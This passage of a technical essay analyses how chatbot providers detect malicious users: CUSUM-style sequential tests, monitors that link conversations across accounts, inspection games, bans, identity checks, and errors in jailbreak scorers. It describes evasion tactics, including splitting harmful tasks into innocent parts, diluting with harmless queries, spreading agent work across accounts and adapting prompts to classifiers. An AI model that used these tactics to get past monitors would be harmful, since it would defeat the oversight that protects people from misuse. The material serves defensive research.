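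The share of flagged accounts that are malicious depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are malicious. About 90 per cent of flagged accounts would be malicious if the base rate were one in 1,000, but only about 8 per cent if it were one in 100,000.

A defender who wants to be more certain can wait for more evidence. Raising the share from 47 to 90 per cent requires a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 instead of 9,000. This moves the threshold to 11.4, which takes about eight more attacker messages to reach. But choosing that threshold requires knowing the base rate, which the defender can't find by counting attackers because it only knows about the ones it has caught.

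### CUSUM and changes in behaviour

Wald's test assumes that an account is malicious from its first message or not at all. But someone may steal an honest user's account, or the user may become malicious. If the defender kept adding up the scores, 500 ordinary messages would lower the total to about −76, and a thief would then need almost 290 messages to raise it to 9.1.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page published it in 1954, also for quality control. If ℓ is the latest message's contribution (2.30 or −0.20 here), the rule is

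*W*(new) = max(0, *W*(old) + ℓ),

with an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. A long clean record earns an account no credit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show that the rule amounts to considering every possible moment at which the behaviour might have changed and using the most suspicious one.

A CUSUM monitor never classifies an account as benign, so any benign account that stays open long enough will set it off. The relevant measure is therefore the average time between false alarms. A threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 benign messages between false alarms, and an attacker reaches it after about 31 messages. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case detection delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, calls this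 the first optimality result for the problem, and later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same standard.

The 31 messages match the earlier figure, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits false alarms per message rather than per account. A service with a million users who each send 20 messages a day could have up to 2,000 false alarms daily. Reducing that limit to two a day means raising the threshold by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, to 16.1. An attacker then gets about 54 messages before detection, less than double the original 31.

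A filter that checks each message separately corresponds to an older method, the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation with a limit. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, whereas CUSUM is much better at finding small changes soon afterwards. If one reply could do serious damage, the defender still needs the filter, because an alarm 31 messages later would come too late to prevent it.

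### When the evidence does not add up

Benign users don't all have the same flag rate. A crime novelist or a security tester might have 10 per cent of their messages flagged. Their total would then rise by about 0.048 per message, and a CUSUM monitor would raise an alarm after about 190 messages. If ten of the 10,000 accounts belonged to such users, and all ten eventually set off an alarm, the malicious share of suspects would fall from 47 to about 8 per cent.

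The mix of users also changes over time. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a related alarm that checks for changes in the distribution of a classifier's scores. Its false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data.

The novelist's messages are also unlikely to be independent. If they are all about the same poisoning, the monitor may flag four of them for the same reason. Four independent flags would multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 10,000, but if the last three only repeat the first, the correct factor is 10. The defender could correct for this by giving less weight to repeated flags on one topic.

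CUSUM also requires the average step to be negative for benign users and positive for attackers. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a monitor that relies on the average step being positive for attackers. It scores the risk of each turn in a conversation, converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds of benign conversations and adds the result to a CUSUM total. The reasoning is that risk rises steadily from turn to turn in an attack.

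Subtracting the benign average leaves a benign user's total with an average step of zero, but the theory requires a negative one. The total therefore has no tendency to fall, and the average time before it reaches a threshold by chance grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. This may hardly matter in a conversation of a few turns, but it would cause many false alarms on an account with years of history.

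In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) added their own CUSUM rule to a published design for a conversation monitor, and it caught only about 12 per cent of successful jailbreaks in attacks spread over four turns. The assumption of a positive average step failed because each turn looked polite and harmless, so its score stayed in the benign range and nothing accumulated. Four turns would also be very few for detecting a weak signal. In the worked example, an attacker would set off the alarm within four messages only if the monitor flagged all of them, which has a probability of 0.16 per cent.

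### Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts

The same difficulty arises when an attacker divides a harmful task into questions that are harmless individually. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They assume the attacker uses a weak model without safeguards, which runs on the attacker's own computer, and the defender's strong model, which has safeguards. The strong model answers the questions and the weak one combines the answers.

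A useful test question must be too hard for the weak model and objectionable enough for the strong model to refuse. Strong models without strict safeguards must also agree on its answer, which is evidence that the answer is right. Of 4,800 questions that GPT-4.1 generated, 50 on biology met all the conditions, and there were additional ones on cybersecurity. The questions are multiple-choice, so models will get some right by guessing.

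Splitting the questions helped most against the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered 1 per cent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, 19 per cent under the best ordinary jailbreak and 51 per cent when the questions were split. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less and answered 65 per cent correctly when asked directly. Splitting raised its score to 82 per cent, somewhat below the 89 per cent reached with the best jailbreaks.

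Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tested how well a monitor could recognise the parts of harmful questions. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was hard because the harmless items were parts of questions on similar subjects that leading models will answer.

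Judging the user instead of the message helped. For each user, the defender keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious messages and gives them to a model that decides whether the user is malicious. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and even more, from 0.71 to 0.86, with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model.

Keeping the most suspicious messages works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can fill with harmless questions. But dilution still caused many more false positives for every classifier that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried. In the worked example, if the attacker sends two harmless messages with every harmful one, the flag rate drops from 20 to 8 per cent and the average step becomes very slightly negative, so the original test catches the attacker only by luck. A test designed for a rate of 8 per cent would still work,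 but it would take about 170 messages instead of 31, and nearly 60 of the 170 would be harmful. Dilution therefore delays detection without preventing it, and it uses up the attacker's query budget.

A list of the most suspicious messages has a different weakness, because it omits how many clean messages surround them. At a flag rate of 2 per cent, a benign user will average 30 flagged messages in 1,500, enough to fill the list. The judge should therefore know how long the list took to fill.

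### Linking sessions and accounts

This benchmark assumes that the defender can trace every question to one user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) drops that assumption and lets the attacker create accounts freely. In the attack, a supervising model has the whole task and gives small parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents run on separate accounts, and the monitor does not observe the supervisor.

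The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises by itself. When it directed GPT-5.2 agents that were not told the purpose of their work, the two models together solved between 37 and 40 per cent. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught about a fifth of these distributed attacks at a modest false-positive rate. It caught almost all attacks that split the task within a single conversation.

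The stateful monitor links conversations by what they are about:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this list with the centres of existing clusters, and either adds the request to the nearest one or starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from.
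4. If the request scores high, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the request alongside the related entries and decides whether to allow it.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Only a few requests reach the last step, so about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

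In their tests, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted a campaign, meaning all the conversations that belong to one attack, as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
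| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings, but caught fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic. When tuned more aggressively, with 100 times as much harmless traffic, it caught 85 per cent of campaigns and refused at least once in 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse at least once in 9 per cent of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier.

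These false-positive rates are far above the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example. If one conversation in 10,000 were part of an attack, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent would interrupt about 147 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, even if it caught every attack. The harmless traffic came from traces of coding agents and web chats, so it may have included few of the legitimate security teams whose work most resembles an attack.

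### The red-team exercise

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the stateful monitor for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, though a deployed system would keep the scores private.

They found that parts of one attack could end up in separate clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues changed the design to address both problems. The monitor caught 82 per cent of 644 sessions that tried to mislead the language model in the last step, and all 29 that split a task within one conversation. These figures come from an exercise against several versions of the monitor, so they aren't a clean measure of the final one.

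The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose only for the first few thousand tokens. The same was true of ordinary jailbreaks, which the monitor had not been designed to catch. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues explain that adaptive attackers reuse variants of the same attempt across sessions, even when they switch accounts.

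This gives the defender an advantage that the earlier models of search leave out. An attacker learns from a failed attempt by sending something similar and comparing the results, and the similarity lets the defender link the attempts. Unrelated attempts would be harder to link, but the attacker would learn less from them. Learning therefore carries a risk for the attacker that increases with the number of attempts, although the exercise didn't measure how much success red-teamers would lose by avoiding repetition.

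### Several hidden monitors

A hidden monitor writes its score to a log without changing the reply, so the attacker has nothing to adjust to until the defender acts on the score.

Leong's experiments suggest that a monitor the attacker hasn't targeted can help expose attacks. An automated attack altered 49 harmful prompts until one classifier scored them as safe. Comparing its scores with those of a second classifier exposed 37 of the 49, and using the best alternative as the second classifier exposed 46. In a separate test, an attacker that could see inside both classifiers and targeted both at once got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. The tests used different models and few prompts, but they support keeping the second classifier secret.

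Several monitors would also speed up the sequential test if their errors were independent. Suppose each of two monitors flags 2 per cent of benign messages and 20 per cent of an attacker's. Both would then flag an attacker's message 100 times as often as a benign one, and the alarm would come after about 15 attacker messages instead of 31. With ten such monitors, it would come after about three messages.

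Real monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The figure fits a standard formula for *n* equally correlated measurements,

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.21, the effective number can never exceed 1/0.21 ≈ 4.8, however many judges the defender adds. If the same discount applied to the ten monitors in the example, they would need about nine messages, three times as many as independent ones.

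A defender can't remove this dependence just by choosing better models. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also finds more agreement among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. Errors should overlap less among monitors that use different evidence, such as the draft, the account's history and the pattern of use across accounts, than among ten models that all read the same message. A defender who treats the scores as independent will overestimate the evidence and raise more false alarms than planned.

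### What the defender cannot learn

The defender cannot infer intent from accumulated scores if benign and malicious users would send the same messages. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so each message adds zero to the total. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of a man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. His questions to ChatGPT reportedly included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people must ask for ordinary reasons. The defender can estimate how often such questions come from someone dangerous, but that estimate describes a group of users and may be wrong about any one of them.

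The defender also doesn't know who is behind an account. If an attacker sends thirty-one messages from one account, its total reaches about 9.2 on average, but if each message comes from a different account, no total can exceed 2.30. Clustering can regroup the messages, but only by subject, so the defender might mistake a class of students working on the same security exercise for one attacker with thirty accounts, or an attacker whose subtasks have little in common for several unrelated people. When a family or an office shares an account, one total combines the behaviour of several people.

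Finally, the defender sees only what happens on its own service. An attacker can plan the task elsewhere, put some of the questions to another company's model and combine the answers on a private computer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets, with an outside program dividing the work into small requests that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation afterwards by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, which was possible because enough of the work had passed through its systems. If an attacker sends each company only a few of the parts, none of them may have enough evidence to raise an alarm, even if their combined records would be conclusive.

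## Audits, bans and the cost of a new account

When an account's total reaches the alarm threshold, the defender can close the account or have a person review it. Either step can stop later attempts. It can also deter people from attacking at all, but only if they have something to lose.

In a zero-sum game, the defender can't deter the attacker by threatening a harsher response. Whatever hurts the attacker helps the defender equally, so the defender is already hurting the attacker as much as it can. This is still true when the game is repeated. Each player can use its best single-round strategy every time, so the average payoff is the single-round value however long the game lasts. A ban makes the game non-zero-sum, because the attacker loses an account and the defender gains nothing of equal worth.

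### How often to review

The earlier review game, in which the defender decides whether to have a person check a conversation, is a small inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s.

Suppose an attack gains the attacker *g* if nobody reviews it and costs the attacker *p* if a reviewer catches it. At a review rate *r*, an attack is worth (1 − *r*)*g* − *rp*, which is zero when

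*r* = *g*/(*g* + *p*).

With *g* = 1, the attacker is indifferent at a review rate of 10 per cent if *p* = 9 and 80 per cent if *p* = 0.25. For the defender, suppose each review subtracts 1 from the payoff and each caught attack adds 50. Reviewing breaks even when the attack rate is 1/50, so the equilibrium attack rate is 2 per cent.

| | Penalty *p* = 9 | Penalty *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 10% | 80% |
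| Attack rate | 2% | 2% |
| Attacks that get through, per 10,000 conversations | 180 | 40 |
| Defender's average loss per conversation | 1 | 1 |
| The same loss if the defender commits to its review rate | just over 0.10 | just over 0.80 |

A larger penalty lowers the review rate but doesn't change the attack rate. The review rate has to keep the attacker indifferent, so it changes when the penalty changes the attacker's payoffs. The attack rate stays the same because it depends on the defender's payoffs. With fewer reviews, more attacks get through. The defender reviews less but loses more to attacks, and ends up no better off.

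Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for speeding drivers and the police. He thinks people miss it because they assume a rational opponent won't respond to what they do. A higher fine may reduce speeding at first, but the police then patrol less and the speeding returns. Rewarding drivers who obey the law has the same effect in his model. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game to fit mostly UK research on crime and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

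Tsebelis's result depends on the defender reviewing less when attacks become rare, which a defender that commits to a review rate doesn't do. As in the earlier review game, it can deter attacks by promising slightly more than the equilibrium rate. The penalty now matters, because a smaller one would require many more reviews. Maschler introduced this kind of inspector leadership in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes the commitment as a roulette wheel that decides, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place. A chatbot company could perhaps make its promise verifiable by letting an outside auditor check the rate.

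### Where the score comes in

The equilibrium also requires enough potential attackers for attacks to reach 2 per cent of conversations. If only one message in 10,000 is an attack, a random review costs 1 and saves 0.005 on average, so the defender has no reason to review at random, whatever the penalty.

A monitor's score makes deterrence cheaper because reviewers can focus on the messages most likely to be attacks. If, as before, the monitor flags 20 per cent of an attacker's messages and 2 per cent of a benign user's, reviewing half of the flagged messages gives each attack a 10 per cent chance of review. This costs about 0.01 per message, a tenth of what random reviews would cost for the same deterrence. The policy is worth its cost if attacks would otherwise make up more than one message in 5,000. If attacks were rarer, the score would have to be more accurate to justify the cost.

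An attacker who finds prompts that score low will also escape these reviews, so the defender still needs to check some unflagged messages at random.

### When the inspector can run out

Dresher studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than nights and faces an attacker who can see each inspection. In an example with three nights and one inspection, the attacker wants to attack once, and gets +1 for an undetected attack and −1 if caught.

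If the inspector picks one of the three nights at random, the attacker can wait for the inspection and attack the following night. The inspection happens before the third night with probability 2/3, and if it hasn't happened by then, the attacker doesn't attack. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore 2/3.

The best schedule favors later nights. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect with probability 1/4 on the first night and, if the inspection is still unused, with probability 1/3 on the second and 1 on the third. This limits the attacker's expected payoff to 1/2. If the attacker couldn't see the inspection, picking a night at random would limit it to 1/3. A defender who wants to deter attacks should therefore publish its review rate but hide the individual reviews.

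Von Stengel's model also allows several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material where the last theft completes a bomb. A harmful task split into parts has a similar structure. The penalty is proportional to the reward for the violation that the inspector catches, and the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many earlier violations succeeded, so an inspector who can't know that number can still use it.

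### When a banned user can come back

Dresher's game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but a banned chatbot user can often open another account. The penalty for being caught is then only the cost of the new account.

Suppose someone gets $5 of benefit a month from an account, after paying for it, and discounts the future by 2 per cent a month (δ = 0.98). Losing access permanently costs them 5 × 0.98/0.02 = $245. If a successful attack is worth $100 to them, a review rate of 29 per cent is enough to deter them. If they can replace the account for $10, the penalty falls to $10 and the required rate rises to 91 per cent. Patience makes deterrence easier in a repeated game only if players can't start again under another name.

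*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for online communities. In its model, members meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members. Everyone can cooperate if names are permanent, because a member who cheats faces punishment in the next round, but when names are free, the cheat returns as a newcomer instead.

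Members can still sustain a good deal of cooperation by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". A cheat who changes names then has to pay again. If full cooperation is worth 1 per round, the average payoff under this arrangement is about

1 − α/(2 − α).

With α = 10 per cent, that is 0.947, so the community loses about 5 per cent because names are easy to replace. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear much of the loss, since nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new names.

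A chatbot company can impose dues by giving new accounts lower limits or withholding its most sensitive features from them. Users then have a reason to protect a good record, but attackers also have a reason to steal accounts that have one. That risk is a reason to keep using a monitor such as CUSUM that gives no credit for past good behaviour.

An entry fee is simpler but affects people unequally. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, the same fee burdens poor members 100 times more than wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy keeps the poor out. They also mention a bond, which a member forfeits for misbehaving. A bond needs a central authority to judge behaviour, which a chatbot company already does. But an honest user whom the company misjudged would lose the bond as well as the account.

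### The cost of a first success

Bans also raise the price of an attack for people they don't deter. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, *c* the cost of an attempt, *K* the price of an account and *n* the number of attempts before a ban. If *q* stays the same throughout, the attacker needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and the expected cost of a first success is

(*c* + *K*/*n*)/*q*.

If each try costs $0.05 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a success costs $50 on average. If the defender bans each account after 20 tries and a new one costs $10, each try costs another $0.50 and the total rises to $550. (It is about $555 if the attacker pays in full for the last, partly used account.) Accounts now make up most of the cost, so the defender can raise it further by detecting attackers sooner or making accounts more expensive. Banning accounts after five tries would raise the total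 to $2,050, while keeping the 20-try limit and charging $100 per account would raise it to $5,050. Halving the attacker's chance of success would only double the cost, from $550 to $1,100.

Under these assumptions, the bans deter anyone to whom a success is worth less than $550, but do little against a well-funded group that values one at $1 million. The amount an attacker spends before succeeding also varies widely around the average. An attacker who stops after 100 tries has spent at most $55 and has a 9.5 per cent chance of having succeeded. An adaptive attacker's *q* may rise from one attempt to the next, so a real attack could cost less than the formula's estimate. Measured costs are a better guide where they exist.

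Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that switching accounts has drawbacks beyond the purchase price. The attacker may need new payment details each time, and the pattern of opening and abandoning accounts may look suspicious. They suggest that companies might make disposable accounts harder to get, for example by checking identities or payment methods more strictly.

### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

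Companies already ban accounts in large numbers. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and a later update (Anthropic, 2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, gives a figure of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, citing Anthropic's published data.

These totals don't measure how many people the bans deterred. A fall from 1.1 million to 690,000 could mean fewer violations or less effective detection. The bans also cover more than jailbreaks, since Anthropic may close accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. Because one person can have many accounts, the number of bans may also be higher than the number of people banned.

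Anthropic has also begun to check some users' identities. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) preserves two versions of the company's help page on the subject. Anthropic says it checks identities to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, and tells users they may have to verify themselves when they use certain capabilities.

Tying a check to particular capabilities is a step towards vetted access, in which a company offers its most sensitive features only to people it has approved. In the inspection game, approved users have more to lose, because they can't easily replace an approved identity, and fewer of them should be malicious. Vetting can also help honest users whose work resembles an attack, such as security testers, because the company can take their jobs into account when many of their messages are flagged.

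Governments can impose cruder rules about who may use a model. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. A rule based on nationality excludes many honest people, and nationality is weak evidence of what any one user intends to do.

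### Wrongful bans and lost privacy

Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3.3 per cent of the appeals. The rate of wrongful bans may be different, because most banned users never appealed. There were about 1,700 wrongful bans if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, or about 47,000 if they were wrongly banned as often as those who appealed and the campaign's total of 1.45 million bans is right. Neither figure includes mistakes that Anthropic failed to correct on appeal.

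Everything that makes a ban a better deterrent also makes a mistaken ban worse. Someone banned by mistake can replace a free account, but not a verified identity that is on a blocklist. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because users who behave well may still be penalised. With *g* = 1 and *p* = 9, if a fifth of the reviews of honest users end in the same penalty, the review rate needed to deter an attack rises from 10 to about 12 per cent. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that even when inspections produce false alarms, the inspected party still complies, under reasonable assumptions, if the inspector announces the procedure in advance.

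Identity checks take away honest users' anonymity. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which couldn't function if members had to use their real names. People also ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and may not ask if they have to show a passport first.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given service. They illustrate it with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The user writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it inside and signs the outside. An intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person hasn't applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the user can then show to the service. In practice, a cryptographic method called a blind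 signature replaces the envelope.

The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one, and the service knows the pseudonym but not the person. The service can still enforce a ban because a user can never get a second pseudonym, but this also makes wrongful bans especially serious. The intermediary might match people to pseudonyms by watching when each new one first appears, so users should wait a random length of time before using theirs.

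### Models that attackers can run themselves

A ban does little to deter someone who can get the same help elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no account to lose and no monitor. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that modest further training can remove such a model's safeguards.

One experiment tested how much a guarded model adds to what an attacker can already do with an open-weight model. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, answered 73 per cent of the harmful biology questions alone, and still 73 per cent when it could put parts of each question to GPT-5. It answered 85 per cent with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 405B gained much more from GPT-5, going from 34 to 71 per cent, partly because it refused some of the questions when asked directly. Qwen3's own score is probably too high, because it was one of the models whose agreement decided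 which answers counted as correct.

In the inspection game, *g* is only the advantage that the defender's model gives over the best private alternative. As that advantage shrinks, attackers have less reason to attack the defender's model and less to lose from a ban. An attacker with a copy of the same model may still want the defender's service for its faster hardware or its connections to useful tools. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of a model that produces one token a second on the attacker's computer and 100 a second on the defender's. After a ban, the attacker could still run the model, but only at the slower speed.

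## When the scorer is wrong

The resources needed for a first jailbreak depend on how often attempts succeed. Researchers rarely count successes by hand and usually have a program, often another language model, mark each reply as a success or a failure. This scorer makes mistakes, and a long attack produces many replies that it could mislabel.

### Correcting the count

A scorer's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it also marks as successes. If a share *a* of all replies are real jailbreaks, then on average

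observed rate = TPR · *a* + FPR · (1 − *a*).

Solving for *a* gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a scorer marks 10 per cent of replies as successful jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a true positive rate of 80 per cent. The true jailbreak rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 replies, about 67 are real jailbreaks, and the scorer finds 53 of them. The other 47 of the 100 replies it marks are false positives.

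In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and show that an imperfect scorer overstates low rates and understates high ones. In the example, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 20 per cent, so the scorer makes a system look weaker than it is below that rate and stronger above it.

The correction requires estimates of the two error rates, which come from comparing the scorer's grades with human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with an FPR of 30 per cent and a TPR of 90 per cent, it takes about 200 labelled replies to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, even if the scorer has graded an unlimited number of other replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are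 close, because it divides by the difference between them. If they are equal, the scorer marks the same share of replies as successes whatever the true rate is, so the true rate can't be calculated from its grades.

A count of zero jailbreaks can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a report of no failures puts no upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. For example, if a scorer finds no jailbreaks in 100 replies, and human checks show that it catches 20 per cent of real ones, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15 per cent.

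Using the same scorer on two systems doesn't make their results comparable either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the scorer is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. The measured success rates are nonetheless 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76 per cent and an FPR of 16 per cent on the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent on the second. The paper also cites a real evaluation in which two scorers often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a jailbreak, but rarely made that error with other models.

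Even when the scorer judges a reply correctly, the test can also be wrong to class the request as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had classed as political activities forbidden by OpenAI, and found that answering would clearly have broken the policy in only one case.

### How repeated attempts multiply the errors

Many tests count a goal as achieved if the scorer marks any reply as a jailbreak. If no reply is a real jailbreak and the scorer's false positive rate is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one apparent success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. A test with 100 goals and 100 tries at each would therefore report about 87 false successes.

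The error rates for single replies can't correct this figure. With a TPR of 80 per cent, the formula turns an observed rate of 87 per cent into an estimated true rate of 109 per cent. The tester needs error rates for the whole search. The search's FPR is 87 per cent. If exactly one of the 100 replies is a real jailbreak, the search's TPR is about 97 per cent, because the scorer can mark either that reply or one of the 99 others. These two rates are only about 11 points apart, so an error of one point in the observed rate changes the estimate by more than nine points.

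These figures assume that the scorer errs independently on each reply. If it instead misjudges every reply on the same 2 per cent of goals and no others, the false-success rate stays at 2 per cent however long the attack lasts. Real scorers probably fall in between, so testers have to measure the error rate over whole searches.

A search that keeps its highest-scoring reply has a similar problem. Suppose 100 replies are equally useless, and the scorer's ratings scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest rating will on average be about 1.25 points too high, because the search has selected the scorer's largest overestimate. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by revising whatever scored well, which can produce more replies that the scorer overrates. The FPR then rises during the attack, and an FPR estimated from a random sample of replies will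 be too low.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repeating requests verbatim, with no other attack. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A search for refusal phrases, which counts any reply without one as a success, gave a success rate of 100 per cent. A trained classifier gave 80 per cent, and a language model with a detailed rubric gave 50 per cent. With only one reply per request, all three scorers had given 0 per cent. An informal manual check of the repeated attempts found at least one real success for about 42 per cent of the requests. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed both real weaknesses and scoring errors, in proportions that depended on the scorer.

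### Replies that comply but do not help

Some errors come from counting any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack reported to succeed 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4. The replies they got were generally vacuous or incoherent. An empty jailbreak like this avoids a refusal but gives the attacker nothing useful.

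The StrongREJECT scorer uses a language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

To test it, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies to 60 forbidden requests, using 17 attacks and four target models. They included a model without safety training so that the sample would contain enough harmful replies. Five people rated the replies, and the researchers treated the median rating as correct. The table compares some of the scorers on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each scorer's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

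| Scorer | Average bias | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Scorer from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

A scorer with positive bias overstates the attacker's success. Searching for refusal phrases overstated it by almost half the scale and tended to rank less effective attacks higher. The moderation classifier understated it by missing harmful replies. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries an attack needs, using an OpenAI moderation classifier to decide when an attack had succeeded. If their classifier missed as much as this one, their query counts are too high.

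Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap between scorers. A search for refusal phrases counted one attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases, the classifier counted 94, and a model using StrongREJECT's rubric counted 4. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two scorers and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 just repeated the request instead of answering it. The gap was reversed for another attack, where the classifier counted no successes and the rubric counted 56 out of 150. Disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong, since they may define success differently.

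Empty jailbreaks are common partly because attacks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 attacks to forbidden requests and sent them to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. They also applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

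### Sensitivity to style

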